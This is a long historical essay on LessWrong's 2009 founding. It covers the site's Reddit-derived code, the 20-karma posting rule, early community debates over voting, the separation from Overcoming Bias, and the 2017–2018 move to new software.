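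A shortage of people who knew Python was only part of the trouble. A reader in the bug thread had written his own program to gather all of a member's comments on one page. He had not offered it as an improvement to LessWrong because he could not understand the site's code, and he asked whether it was documented. In early 2010 another member wrote working code for polls and expected it to go live within a week or two. But in autumn 2011 the organisers of a prize for volunteers still gave better support for polls as an example of a change somebody might make.

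The $250 prize for the best introduction to the code had a deadline of 25 October and attracted no entries, although one person had promised to submit something. Wes estimated that a programmer with experience of Python and websites would need one to three days to become effective, and that one without web experience would need three to seven, but he warned that programmers are notorious for underestimating. Some of what they had to learn was specific to Reddit. The code used PostgreSQL, a relational database, unusually, as a simple store of labelled values.

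Getting a copy of the site to run was hard enough that volunteers built tools for it. *Hacking on LessWrong Just Got Easier* offered a virtual machine, a simulated computer with the site already installed. In January 2012 Morendil, in *Hacking Less Wrong made easy*, objected that this left people with a black box in which they could not use their own editor, and supplied scripts that built the machine step by step. The first reader to report on the scripts ran into an error with the installation tools, searched for an answer, and stopped for the night without solving it.

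The fork also meant that LessWrong got Reddit's later improvements only if somebody copied them across. In October 2009 Reddit introduced a comment ranking called "best". The existing "top" ranking subtracted downvotes from upvotes, which favoured early comments because more people saw them. "Best" estimated the proportion of readers who would vote a comment up, allowing for the uncertainty when there were few votes. A late comment with nine upvotes and no downvotes could outrank an early one with forty upvotes and ten downvotes. LessWrong adopted the method only years later, after John Simon did the work and Wes integrated it.

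Reddit had withheld its protections against abuse in 2008, so LessWrong had to start without any. One member used the karma system against people whose politics he disliked, and the moderators lacked the tools to stop him. The *Timeline of the rationality community* records that the site temporarily disabled downvoting on 1 December 2016. Reddit's protections might not have helped, since they were developed on a much larger site with different problems.

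### The replacement

People had discussed replacing the software well before 2017. The maintainers had little objection as long as the old posts and links survived. But they could test small changes to the existing site one at a time, while new software meant switching everything at once, and no candidate was obviously better.

In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0* (June 2017), Oliver Habryka, Ben Pace and Matthew Graves acknowledged that Reddit's code had been a stable platform in the early years and counted LessWrong among the few successful forks of it. But they wrote that it had become hard to extend because it was old, complex and monolithic, meaning that its parts depended too closely on one another to be changed separately. They added that almost every developer who had tried to contribute had given up. One might discount their complaints a little because they were promoting a new program,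 but the volunteers' experiences from 2009 to 2012 support what they wrote.

Habryka wrote, for example, that with the new code he could add link posts, which send the reader to another website, in an afternoon. On the old site, that had meant three weeks of collecting permissions and hiring a contractor who first had to understand the fork, even though Reddit's program had been made for links. His complaint was as much about ownership as about code. The wiki's administration page listed the repository's owner as question marks, with "Trike?" as a guess.

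The new version used current tools for building websites, with documentation that newcomers could read. Its developers planned better ways of spotting abusive voting and a scheme called "Eigenkarma", in which a member's votes would count for more if trustworthy members had voted for that member. This resembled the trust metrics a reader had recommended in 2008. Habryka reported funding of $80,000 from the Centre for Effective Altruism and $10,000 from a private donor for salaries and running costs.

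An open beta of the new site began on 20 September 2017. *LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20* promised a vote afterwards and said that the old site would probably become an archive if members rejected the new one. The team called the vote in March 2018. Some members wanted to wait, and a comment on *Leaving beta voting on moving to LessWrong.com* argued that the meetup pages, the community's main source of new people, had to work first. The new software moved to LessWrong.com that month.

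The fork lasted nine years. It gave Yudkowsky a working community site after a newcomer had worked on it for less than two months. The replacement took two people working full-time about nine months from the announcement to the final move, although they were attempting more and had a large archive to carry over. Borrowing Reddit's code was a sensible choice for a site that might have failed within a year. If there was a mistake, it was continuing to rely on occasional volunteers and a part-time team after it was clear that the site would last.

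Staying closer to Reddit's code would not have kept LessWrong's software viable permanently. Reddit's engineers were themselves moving away from the "monolithic" program, and according to Slashdot's *Reddit's Main Code Is No Longer Open Source*, they stopped updating the public version in September 2017. The Effective Altruist Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively, ran on a fork of LessWrong's fork. *EA Forum 2.0 initial announcement* said that this technology was reaching the end of its life, and the forum moved to LessWrong's new code. LessWrong has since converted that code to another framework, NextJS, through what *EA Forum update migrating to a new codebase* calls "extremely large AI generated changes".

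## Opening the site to posts by members

The domain was registered on 10 December 2008. On 26 February 2009, Yudkowsky announced on Overcoming Bias, in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong*, that a beta test version of the site was live. Readers could register, comment and vote, but only administrators could publish posts, and he had not yet brought over any old ones. He wanted to find out whether the site was stable and how threads and votes affected the tone of the comments. He let members publish posts a week later, on 5 March.

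The first traces of LessWrong are an About page of 23 February, a first prompt for readers on the 25th and a developer's test image early on the 26th. GreaterWrong's archive dates the beta announcement to 27 February, but it uses Universal Time, and in the United States it was still the evening of the 26th. Some reference pages wrongly give 1 February as the launch date. The archive, which now mixes posts from LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, has only one item for that day, the third part of a story about aliens that Yudkowsky was serialising on Overcoming Bias. The EA Forum dates the founding to early March, which matches when the site opened to members.

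### The 20-point rule

In *Posting now enabled*, Yudkowsky (2009) required newcomers to earn 20 karma from upvotes on their comments before publishing a post. An administrator, such as Yudkowsky or Hanson, could also give someone temporary permission to post, though Yudkowsky did not expect to do this much in the long run.

At first, the rule was easier to meet than it sounds. Each comment still earned its author a free point, so twenty comments were enough if nobody voted them down. Yudkowsky knew about this but gave fixing it a low priority. One newcomer, puzzled by his points, wondered whether his mother was online upvoting everything he wrote. A member called swestrup had 19 points and expected his next comment to take him to 20. In it, he asked what would happen if people thought he was gaming the system. The comment's score dropped to −2 within seconds and then recovered. He had downvoted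 it once himself to see whether the site would let him. Another member thought cheating hardly mattered, because a successful cheat gained only the ability to post.

The editors of Overcoming Bias had vetted each outsider's essay, but on LessWrong a member with a good enough record as a commenter could post without anyone's approval. Yudkowsky thought he should be ready to accept somewhat lower standards than "OB-level advance screening" had allowed, since after publication members could vote an annoying post "into oblivion" and editors could decline to promote it.

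This suited people who liked to comment. It was less convenient for someone with a single story to offer, like Kai Chang, who would now have had to spend time in other people's discussions first or ask an administrator for an exception.

One member asked whether posts had to be about rationality itself or could apply it to particular subjects. Yudkowsky called applying it dangerous, at least for the time being, but was willing to accept posts that did so if they taught something new about rationality. He told members to let the market decide, by which he meant themselves. He also told them to be wary of "rational" arguments for conclusions they already liked, and to demand more insight from a post the further it strayed from rationality. Members could post links to other sites, preferably with a short description, but editors might not promote those posts.

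Editors promoted selected posts to the front page. *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009) lists their criteria as substantive new content, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance, and describes promoted posts as a filtered stream for casual or busy readers. Votes were thus one consideration among several, and the editors kept control over what most visitors saw first. This was close to the plan in "Whither OB?", except that members now had to earn the right to post.

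The About page is dated 23 February but was edited later, so it is a poor guide to the other launch rules. It mentions many posts imported from Overcoming Bias, but the site had none at launch. It also describes a separate discussion area and makes a vote on a post worth ten points, neither of which was true at launch. A comment in *Issues, Bugs, and Requested Features* describes the ten-point vote as a change made after members said that karma was part of their reason for writing. A member later complained that a first post with a score of −3 lost its author thirty points, more than the entrance requirement. Before the change, the same score would have lost the author only three points, which would have been easy to make up.

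### Filling the site

In its first week, the site had hundreds of potential commenters but almost nothing for them to comment on. Yudkowsky started with *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story*, which asked readers how they first came to care about reasoning well. The same question had worked when he put it to everyone at a recent meetup. He offered a joke version of his own story, in which he dug up a silver amulet inscribed with Bayes's theorem (the probability rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence).

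The answers were mostly serious. One man described sitting for what felt like hours in front of a book his grandfather had given him, which promised scientific proof of the Bible, before deciding that he would rather know if he was wrong. Another had refused to eat eggs as a child out of respect for potential chickens, and noticed at about eleven that this did not fit his views on abortion. So many people named Overcoming Bias itself as the turning point that Yudkowsky added a note asking which post it was. The thread now has 414 comments, but people were still answering more than a year later, so the total is not a good measure of the response in the first week.

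Three more prompts followed, one a day: "The Most Important Thing You Learned", "The Most Frequently Useful Thing" and "That You'd Tell All Your Friends". They suited a site where readers could comment but not post, because they gave people something to write about, tested the comment threads and voting, and let readers collect the karma they would need on 5 March.

Hanson contributed two of the first ordinary posts. As Yudkowsky summarised them in *Posting now enabled on Less Wrong*, "Test Your Rationality" (1 March) pointed out that most people easily find reasons to think themselves more rational than others, and asked what a real test would be. "The Costs of Rationality" (3 March) argued that a sincere effort to believe the truth gets in the way of much of ordinary life, and asked readers whether they were willing to accept that. Yudkowsky wrote about skills that experts can't put into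 words, and about a woman who seemed to believe that she had successfully deceived herself. The same summary includes a post by Steve Rayhawk and Anna Salamon, who asked what the equivalent of hand-washing would be for the spread of ideas. Their post was already up when Yudkowsky announced the 20-point rule on Overcoming Bias, so they may well have had an administrator's permission.

On 12 March, Yudkowsky began a series, now known as "The Craft and the Community", on how people who care about reasoning might work together. It opened with "Raising the Sanity Waterline" and ended six weeks later with "Go Forth and Create the Art!" In between, he asked how a school of rationality could tell whether its teaching worked, whether humanists could achieve as much together as religious groups do, and how people should give money. In a passage that akkartik.name (2009) quoted on 26 March, he argued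 that a rational group must tolerate agreement as well as disagreement. He thought the surrounding culture emphasised only heroic defiance.

Members quickly took up the subject of the series in their own posts. On the day Yudkowsky published "Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate", jimrandomh posted "Support That Sounds Like Dissent", about supporters who mention only their objections and so give a false picture of the general reaction. He suggested they begin with "I agree with your conclusion, but". Hanson contributed "Rational Me or We?" and "Most Rationalists Are Elsewhere". On 31 March, swestrup, who had been one point short of the threshold on the first day, published "Building Communities vs. Being Rational".

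### The restriction on AI

In spring 2009, the About page asked members to avoid mentioning the singularity or artificial general intelligence (AI able to handle the full range of tasks that people can) until the end of April, "to prevent topic drift while this community blog is being established". The page no longer includes the request, but a member quoted it at the time. According to LessWrong's *Topic That Must Not Be Named*, members began calling these "the topics that must not be named", and occasionally called the Singularity Institute the institute that must not be named.

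The restriction kept AI, Yudkowsky's own main interest, off his new site. He had recently written a great deal about AI on Overcoming Bias, and many of the first members came from there, so without the restriction they could easily have continued the same arguments.

Members enforced the rule themselves, though some were unsure what it covered. When one listed his unorthodox opinions on AI in a thread for unusual beliefs, another told him that the subject had to wait until May and that the discussion should go no further. Somebody asked whether the ban covered thought experiments featuring Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices. One member proposed a sister site for AI, running on the same code, and Salamon thought this might keep the two subjects apart even after May. Another objected that people still couldn't mention AI in a reply where it was highly relevant, and suggested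 labels that would let readers hide topics.

### The progress report

Yudkowsky gave the first figures in his progress report, *Less Wrong*. The site had 12,428 comments on 113 articles, 100 of which had appeared since members gained the right to post. It averaged 110 comments per article, compared with about 17 per post in Overcoming Bias's first year.

The progress report has a date of 24 April, but the figures are about a month older. The choice of date makes a large difference to the rate of posting:

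| Date of the count | Days since 5 March | Posts per day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | 19 | 5.3 |
| 24 April | 50 | 2.0 |

A commenter wrote under the progress report that his own first comment was a month old, as was Yudkowsky's "original and now edited post". The archive supports this. LessWrong's post lists have 50 items for 12 to 21 March, or five a day, and nine more for the next two days. If members posted at the same rate from 5 to 11 March, they reached 100 posts on about 24 March. The surviving lists have more than 150 posts for parts of the period alone, so the total was far higher by 24 April. A few of these posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, but not nearly enough to explain the difference. Yudkowsky apparently revised the text in April without updating the number of articles, since the text mentions an argument about two tiers of rationality by a member called Alicorn, whose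 post "Two-Tier Rationalism" is dated 17 April.

The number of comments, which implies an average of 110 per post, is harder to accept. The 59 listed posts from 12 to 23 March have about 93 comments each today, including replies that came months or years later. The busiest thread Yudkowsky mentioned, a survey of beliefs that most other members did not share, had 314 comments when he wrote and has 670 now. The average could have been 110 in March only if the posts of 5 to 11 March were much busier than the rest. The total may have included deleted comments, or Yudkowsky may have updated it in April without updating the number of articles. The true average was probably below 110, but still several times the average on Overcoming Bias in its first year.

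Yudkowsky wrote that the pace of posting exceeded his highest hopes, and concluded that the lack of automatic posting on Overcoming Bias had been "a much greater barrier to potential contributors than I realized". The list of authors supports his conclusion. At least twenty people published on LessWrong between 12 and 21 March, and Yudkowsky wrote only eleven of the 50 posts. Scott Alexander, who then used the name Yvain, wrote nine. Overcoming Bias had only nine authors in its first three and a half weeks. Z. M. Davis, who had not written up his ideas in November, published two posts on LessWrong in April, though perhaps not on the same ideas.

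Easier access probably explains much of the increase in posts, but the figures cannot separate its effect from those of other changes at the time. LessWrong was new, its founder was asking people to contribute, and members could see their scores. Hanson's early request that contributors write half their posts for a wide audience no longer applied, and a link with a sentence or two of description counted as a post. The increase lasted beyond the opening weeks. GreaterWrong lists 50 posts for the nine days to 1 April, and members were still publishing about four a day in the second half of April.

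Some people still found a full post daunting. *Open Thread April 2009* (2009) cited the 69 comments that the previous open thread, a place for remarks on any subject, had drawn in about a week as evidence that such threads were useful even though "almost anyone can post articles". Later in April another member opened a thread called "The ideas you're not ready to post", which now has 264 comments.

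The number of posts does not measure their quality, since a careful essay and a joke count equally. By Yudkowsky's own account, threaded comments encouraged short replies, which would raise the number of comments whether or not the discussion improved. Votes come closer to measuring quality, but members did not vote independently. On 5 March Kaj Sotala admitted that he had felt driven to upvote a rather bland comment because its score was already high. A member called Johnicholas soon explained in "Information Cascades" that once people take existing ratings into account, each further vote carries much less information. The share of members' posts that editors promoted would have helped to measure quality, since editors were supposed to judge content as well as popularity, but Yudkowsky did not report it.

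### Marshall's complaint

The sharpest criticism of the new site came from a user called Marshall, in the comments on the progress report. He agreed that LessWrong encouraged participation, and said he had rarely contributed to Overcoming Bias. But Yudkowsky had claimed that the first comment a reader saw would be highly intelligent, and Marshall called this "sales-talk", writing that the comment was just as likely to be "runaway conformity". He thought members used much of their intelligence to show off their logic on matters of little practical benefit, and had little tolerance for anything outside Yudkowsky's idea of rationality.

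One reader saw some truth in this and blamed the lack of voting guidelines. Without them, he expected people to keep upvoting whatever they agreed with, which would stifle debate. Another commenter reported more conformity, and more punishment of criticism, than they had expected from a community of rationalists.

Marshall returned to the thread a month later, after leaving LessWrong. He said he had been "hounded" out and was probably the first person to experience Yudkowsky's policy of policing the garden. He was alluding to *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, a post of 21 April in which Yudkowsky argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, one prolific fool is enough to lower the level of a discussion and make the place less enjoyable for the people who made it good. Marshall thought the policy would lead to political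 correctness.

Marshall, the departed member whom Yudkowsky suspected of collecting karma dishonestly, replied that he had asked several times why people were voting him down, and that Yudkowsky had responded by asking everyone to vote him down for vagueness. He said that several of his articles had received no comments, and asked why a grown man would want to collect "pixel points".

Another commenter defended the voting with a general rule. Once a reasonably intelligent group has reached a consensus, he wrote, its members treat comments like this:

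| | Well expressed | Poorly expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the consensus | Strongly upvoted | Weakly upvoted or ignored |
| Disagrees with the consensus | Upvoted, with a long discussion | Viciously downvoted |

He thought that people who complain about groupthink usually belong in the bottom right corner, and that they are upset because equally inarticulate people on the other side get away with it. He cited a member called Annoyance, who disagreed sometimes well and sometimes badly, and whose scores varied wildly.

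If this defence is right, so is much of the complaint. Under the rule, members punish clumsy writing only when the writer disagrees with the group, so the votes do depend on opinion. New members often write clumsily, and those who dissent would have more reason to leave. The rule does contradict the stronger charge that LessWrong punished all dissent. The popular thread for unusual beliefs is also evidence against that charge, but weak evidence, because members had invited the dissent.

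Marshall's comments had disappeared with his account, so nobody could judge whether they had deserved their scores, as one reader told him. The reader added that good intentions were not enough and that comments had to contribute to the discussion.

Yudkowsky proposed separate buttons for agreement and quality, but one reader doubted that people could distinguish the two well enough for this to help. He had downvoted only one comment, for reasoning he thought egregiously bad, but he also disagreed with it and could not rule out that this was his real motive. Another reader said he had upvoted several comments for presenting their ideas well, even though he disagreed with them. The first reader expected LessWrong to have no better voters than any other community site and to turn into "Just Another Slashdot", which he did not think would be so terrible.

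## From one joint publication to two separate sites

By the time Marshall and his critics argued about voting, LessWrong was largely separate from Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky had planned to run the two as one publication. In "OB Status Update", which the *Timeline of the rationality community* dates to 27 January 2009, he told readers that Overcoming Bias would change its format and gain a more open sister site, tentatively called "Less Wrong". All posts would appear on LessWrong, where readers would vote on them. The chief editors would promote the posts they approved to Overcoming Bias, which would serve as LessWrong's front page.

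This plan tied the sites together more closely than the hybrid Yudkowsky had favoured in November, in which Overcoming Bias would have continued beside a community site. Taken literally, "all posts" included Hanson's and Yudkowsky's, so the founders' essays would start in the same place as a newcomer's and readers could vote them down too. When a reader worried about the effect of voting, Yudkowsky replied on Overcoming Bias that it was unlikely to make the comments "here" any worse, so he seems to have expected the old blog to run on the new software, or at least get the same features.

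Yudkowsky also treated the archive as shared. Once the site was running, he planned to make posts easier to read in sequence and to organise more of his old posts, "and perhaps some of Robin's", into sequences. He had saved a final series, on building communities of rationalists, so that LessWrong would start with new material. He thought the software needed another one to two weeks of work, in theory, but the beta version opened thirty days later.

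### The route of a post

One reader replied that he had recently had an idea during a debate but had not known how to submit it to the joint publication, or whether he should. He thought that people want wrongdoers among their equals to get what they deserve, but look for the most useful outcome when they have authority over the wrongdoer. Children and their parents, for example, see a bully differently.

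He would have posted the essay on LessWrong without sending it to an editor, and other readers would have voted and commented on it. If the editors liked it, they would have promoted it, moving it from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias along with its comments, tags and place in any sequence. Otherwise, it would have stayed on LessWrong.

The essay had to be removed from LessWrong because, Yudkowsky explained, Google "actually hates duplicate content". When a search engine finds the same text at two addresses, it usually shows only one, which may not be the one the publisher prefers. Links from other sites are also split between the two copies.

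But the method would have hurt LessWrong. The editors would have removed each excellent post they found from the site whose members had written it and voted for it. That would have left LessWrong with the newest posts, which nobody had judged yet, and older ones the editors had rejected, so visitors who wanted to see what the members could do would have got a poor impression.

Some readers had doubts about the name. One took it to mean that the posts were less wrong than average but still wrong, which he did not find encouraging for potential authors. Another complained that "less wrong" returned 47 million search results, against 248,000 for "overcoming bias". But another reader had voted for LessWrong.com because it was easier to remember alongside OvercomingBias.com. There had evidently been a poll, though the *Timeline of the rationality community* has not been able to find it. The suggestion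 that best suited a joint publication was to use the address community.overcomingbias.com, whatever the title. But Yudkowsky already had the separate domain, which made it easier for the sites to separate later because LessWrong did not have to change its address.

### Two descriptions of one plan

Yudkowsky said that if readers did not supply good posts, he, Hanson and Bostrom "may split off OB again". The word "again" suggests that he thought of the plan as a merger. He saw little risk in it because the editors did not have to promote posts they disliked. Bad posts would stay on LessWrong, and at worst Overcoming Bias would have too few good ones.

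One reader thought a shortage of posts was likely. He pointed out that hardly anyone except the two main authors was submitting them, and he doubted that a community format would change this. He liked commenting on other people's posts, but to write good ones regularly he would have to become a "Serious Blogger", and in that case he would rather start his own site.

Another comment in the same thread described the arrangement differently. Yudkowsky was developing a new website and would "tentatively" use his position as an editor of both sites to promote some of its posts to Overcoming Bias. Whether and how long this continued would depend on the quality and relevance of the posts. The writer was almost certainly Hanson, since he called Yudkowsky by his first name, spoke for Overcoming Bias, and set terms that only its chief editor could set.

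Yudkowsky and Hanson may not have had quite the same plan in mind. Yudkowsky had announced a single publication in which every post started on LessWrong. Hanson described LessWrong as Yudkowsky's own project, and Overcoming Bias as an independent blog that would take some posts from it for as long as this worked well. Hanson also required posts to be relevant, so a good post on the wrong subject would have met Yudkowsky's condition but not his. Neither promised that the arrangement would last, and the comments showed that it was not a settled merger.

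### The retreat from the joint plan

The plan changed within a month. Yudkowsky announced the beta version on 26 February in *Tell Your Rationalist Origin Story… at Less Wrong*. He mentioned there that he, Hanson and Bostrom had further discussed the relation between the two sites and revised some of their plans, but he did not say which ones.

On 5 March, in the post that opened LessWrong to members' essays, he described a much looser connection. Each site's sidebar would show the five most recent posts from the other. He had included short summaries of the first LessWrong posts, but told readers not to expect such summaries regularly. The front page of Overcoming Bias (2009), as the Internet Archive saved it two days later, has a link marked "Less Wrong (sister site)".

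A sidebar link was a poor substitute for promotion. It gave readers only a title, and posts were listed because they were recent, regardless of what the editors thought of them. LessWrong members were soon publishing about five posts a day, so a title would have stayed in the list on Overcoming Bias for roughly a day. Overcoming Bias published at least ten posts in the first six days of March, and at that rate its titles would have stayed on LessWrong for about three days. Hanson's two essays for the new site, which must have been obvious candidates for promotion under the January plan, reached the front page of Overcoming Bias only as links with summaries.

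The three men revised the plan while only administrators could publish, and the sidebar arrangement was in place on the day that members gained the right to post. Disappointment with members' posts therefore cannot explain the change, although Yudkowsky had said that the editors might separate the sites if readers did not write good posts.

LessWrong kept the system of promotion, but promoted posts appeared on its own front page, according to its old About page, so a good essay stayed on the site where its author had published it. The same page reserves a right to "move, archive, or otherwise reprint" what members write. The editors would have needed such a right to transfer posts to Overcoming Bias, so the clause may be left over from the joint plan, though it would also be useful for ordinary maintenance. The page names FHI, Bostrom's institute, as the institute that brought readers the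 site. FHI had therefore put its name to both blogs, and LessWrong kept its sponsor when the plan changed.

### Overcoming Bias becomes Hanson's blog

Even with the sidebar links, Overcoming Bias was not yet a personal blog. On 6 March it published a post about artists who look down on their patrons. The post opens by mentioning something "Robin" is always keen to remind people of, so someone other than Hanson wrote it. Andrew Gelman, one of the eight most frequent authors of the first year, was still posting occasionally in the months after the November 2008 election. He found it fun but frustrating, because he probably disagreed with most of the participants on 95 per cent of all issues, but he planned to continue.

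Yudkowsky had nearly stopped posting, however. Of the ten or so posts from the first six days of March, only the notice about LessWrong is recognisably his. Most of the others are about status, economic policy, medicine and the wording of food labels, and one is an invitation to a meetup at Hanson's home in Virginia.

Hanson wrote on the blog's About page in 2009 that a few dozen people had written for Overcoming Bias, but most posts had come from him and his "fantastic co-blogger", Yudkowsky. He said that the topics had drifted, and that when Yudkowsky decided early in 2009 to move to a new sister blog, it seemed a good time to turn Overcoming Bias into his own personal blog. His colleague Tyler Cowen, an economist who wrote for the blog Marginal Revolution, had warned him from the start that the personalities of a blog's main authors define it better than its topic does, and Hanson wrote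 that he had learned Cowen was right.

The exact date of the conversion is uncertain. It came after 6 March, when another contributor was still posting. Yudkowsky writes on his website that he blogged at Overcoming Bias through May 2009 and that the blog "then forked off" LessWrong. Taken literally, this puts the separation at about the end of May, but he was publishing mainly on LessWrong well before then, so the date may be approximate. Late spring 2009 is a reasonable estimate. Hanson also changed his software. The January announcement had an address at TypePad, a commercial blogging service, but the personal blog, which Hanson called "my new site", ran on WordPress, a free program.

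Cowen's warning fits the history of Overcoming Bias well. The blog had a stated topic and more than twenty listed authors, but two people wrote most of it, and readers followed those two to whatever subjects interested them. However, the topic was so loose that the blog's history is poor evidence about whether a narrower topic could have held a larger group of authors together.

Chris Masse, who ran the prediction-market site Midas Oracle, rejected the idea that personalities define a blog. In one of several undated posts collected there under the heading *Robin Hanson*, he offered Freakonomics as proof. Justin Wolfers had moved from Overcoming Bias to Freakonomics, an economics blog hosted by the *New York Times*. Masse argued that it had lasted with one theme, since its co-bloggers were still active years after it started and it had recently invited new guests.

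Freakonomics is an awkward counterexample because it took its name from a bestselling book by Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner. Many readers must have come for those two authors, and others came through the newspaper. Still, it shows that a blog with well-known leading authors can keep a wider group of contributors, which Overcoming Bias had largely failed to do. Masse's other example was his own site. He asked who cared about his personality as long as they got their daily prediction market news. But he also called Hanson "Our Master Of All Universes" throughout, so his readers almost certainly noticed who was writing.

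According to the later About page of Overcoming Bias, Katja Grace, Rob Wiblin and Carl Shulman joined Hanson as co-bloggers in 2012, when he wanted time to write a book. The following year he decided that he had changed his work habits, and the blog became personal again. This version of the page still includes Yudkowsky's move to LessWrong in early 2009, but it leaves out the compliment to him and Cowen's warning.

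### Dividing the archive

When the sites separated, more than two years of posts were divided by author. Yudkowsky's essays went to LessWrong, and everyone else's stayed on Overcoming Bias. This matched the ownership of the texts, since each author keeps the copyright, according to the About pages of both sites. Yudkowsky had written about one post a day since August 2007 on a blog that published roughly two a day, so Overcoming Bias lost perhaps half of its output from that period.

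Many other pages already linked to Yudkowsky's essays. He told readers not to worry about links to the old addresses, because he had arranged forwarding. When someone follows such a link, the browser requests the page from Overcoming Bias, the server returns the new address, and the browser opens the essay on LessWrong. Search engines can follow the same instruction, so they again have only one copy to list. Forwarding has to happen at the old address, so it required Overcoming Bias's cooperation, and Hanson in effect agreed to send some of his own visitors to LessWrong.

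The comments moved too, except for some that were lost. Readers' comments on "OB Status Update", written in January, a month before LessWrong opened, are now on LessWrong. The archive also has 46 comments under "Formative Youth" and 62 under "Markets are Anti-Inductive", two essays from the last days before the beta, listed a few entries below *The Most Important Thing You Learned* (Yudkowsky, 2009). Some of those comments may be more recent.

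Dividing the posts by author was simple for single essays but split up exchanges between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In November and December 2008, the two had debated at length, in separate posts, whether an AI that improved itself could quickly outstrip the rest of the world. After the division, Yudkowsky's half was on LessWrong and Hanson's was on Overcoming Bias. Comments moved with their posts, so anything Hanson had written under one of Yudkowsky's essays also left his blog. The *Timeline of the rationality community* records that Yudkowsky's institute later published both halves together as an e-book.

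A few of Yudkowsky's posts remained on the old site in some form. Overcoming Bias still has the text of his announcement of the beta version and of "Brief Break", his August 2008 post about taking a week off. Both are housekeeping notices of little importance to the Sequences.

### The charge of a purge

Masse saw the forwarded links as an expulsion. He noticed that Wolfers's four posts from 2007 were still on what was now Hanson's personal blog, while Yudkowsky's redirected to LessWrong, and concluded that Wolfers had escaped the "purge". In another post he wrote that the people Hanson had expelled were now coding their own blogging software, and that Hanson was busy coding a WordPress theme for himself.

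Hanson replied that Yudkowsky "was not 'purged'" and had asked to have his old posts moved. He said Wolfers's posts were still there because nobody else had asked for theirs to be moved. Hanson wrote that Yudkowsky had left by choice, to build a community with the help of "fancy comment karma software". He added that the people who wrote LessWrong's software had also written the code for Hanson's new site.

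Hanson was defending himself, but the other evidence supports him. Yudkowsky also writes that he moved the posts himself, because the new site needed content. If Hanson had wanted to get rid of Yudkowsky, he would hardly have forwarded readers to him or hired the same programmers. Masse's only evidence was the redirection, which showed where the posts had gone but not who had wanted them moved.

Masse could have made a better case on behalf of the other contributors. Hanson's reply dealt with old posts, which were safe, but his decision to make the blog personal also affected people who had not asked to leave. Gelman had been planning to keep posting at Overcoming Bias, and so, presumably, had whoever wrote the 6 March post about artists and their patrons. They could have joined LessWrong, where newcomers needed 20 karma to publish.

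## Why the two authors went separate ways

In June 2009, soon after Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog, a LessWrong member asked in an open thread why the two sites had split. The member thought the change of software looked like "just an excuse" for part of the community to break away.

One reader replied that Hanson and Yudkowsky had probably just disagreed about direction. LessWrong made it easier to take part and put its community first, while Overcoming Bias was now openly Hanson's. The reader also noticed that Hanson's About page called Yudkowsky a "fantastic co-blogger", and thought people often write like this to show there are no hard feelings after a professional disagreement has ended a collaboration. But the phrase is weak evidence, because Hanson could have written it even if the two had never disagreed.

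Another commenter objected that the two men could have pursued different goals on one site, because they had little competing content and tags could have kept their subjects apart. The commenter argued that separate sites meant more overhead and a smaller audience for each, so splitting made sense only if the goals contradicted each other. Someone else thought the two authors had been better together and that neither blog was now as appealing.

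Any explanation of the split has to account for two decisions. Yudkowsky started a community site, and then, between late January and early March 2009, he and Hanson dropped their plan to run it and Overcoming Bias as one publication. Some common explanations cover only one decision.

### Lack of time

Both men had said in autumn 2008 that they planned to post less. This explains why the blog's future came up when it did, and why Yudkowsky looked for a format where other people would do most of the writing.

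The editors' lack of time does not explain the separation, since they would have saved effort by choosing members' posts for one shared front page. The new community also gave Yudkowsky more work, because he had to answer bug reports, decide what members could write about and deal with people like Marshall.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson cut back much that winter. Yudkowsky kept up his daily posts until about May. Hanson had set himself three posts a week in late 2007, but the front page of Overcoming Bias (2009) has three recognisably his from the first three days of March alone, although two are short notices. When he wanted more time, in 2012, he took on co-bloggers at Overcoming Bias. If time had been his main problem in 2009, he would probably have done the same then.

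### Hanson's caution about new software

A commenter in the June thread wrote that Hanson had said he was apprehensive about running his blog on new software, and joked that Hanson must once have had a bad experience with over-ambitious hypertext. The joke referred to Xanadu, a project to build a worldwide system of linked documents that began decades before the web and never delivered what it promised.

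Hanson spent time with Xanadu's developers while he worked in Silicon Valley, and in 1990 he helped design an internal prediction market at Xanadu. In a short autobiography, which Midas Oracle includes under the heading *Robin Hanson*, he writes that he had missed the wide-ranging conversations there until he came to George Mason. He is less flattering in a much later recollection. *Book review*, a review of Tom Chivers's *The AI Does Not Hate You*, quotes him as saying that at Xanadu they had to do everything differently. Chivers reports this attitude, that one can rebuild everything, as one explanation for LessWrong's later decline. The reviewer found the explanation puzzling.

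Caution about software could explain the retreat from the joint plan quite well. Under that plan, promoted posts would have moved from LessWrong to Overcoming Bias with their comments and tags, which would have been hard unless both sites ran the same software. If Hanson refused to move more than two years of posts to a fork of Reddit that had only just reached beta testing, little of the plan would have remained except links between the sites. The bugs in LessWrong's first weeks suggest that he would have been right to wait.

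But Hanson could have waited and joined LessWrong later, since Trike fixed many of its early faults. He was also willing to change software, and moved his blog to WordPress with code by the people who had built LessWrong. WordPress was an established program, so the move is consistent with the report that he was wary of a new one, but it shows that he had no general objection to leaving the old system or working with Yudkowsky's programmers. He also had no technical need to make the blog personal, because WordPress could handle a dozen authors as easily as one.

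### The drift of topics

Hanson writes on the About page that the topics had drifted, and then that Yudkowsky decided to move. He does not quite say that the drift caused the move.

By early 2009 the two men were writing about different things. Several of the year's first posts in LessWrong's *2009 Articles Summaries* are from Yudkowsky's "fun theory", about what would make a future worth living in. Hanson was writing about status, politics and the wording on a frozen pizza. Some readers had already noticed the drift, and one who answered *Whither OB* thought the blog strayed further from its core topic than was ideal and asked the editors not to broaden it.

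The subject of Overcoming Bias no longer held its other authors together, which helps explain why it did not remain a group blog after Yudkowsky left. This is less convincing as a reason for him to leave. He had written about quantum mechanics there in 2008, and nobody had made him stop. The new site also began with a narrower range of subjects than the old one. Its members wrote about rationality and avoided AI, which was close to what Hanson had proposed in 2006. One reader who liked Yudkowsky's posts on physics and AI worried in January that the move would end them.

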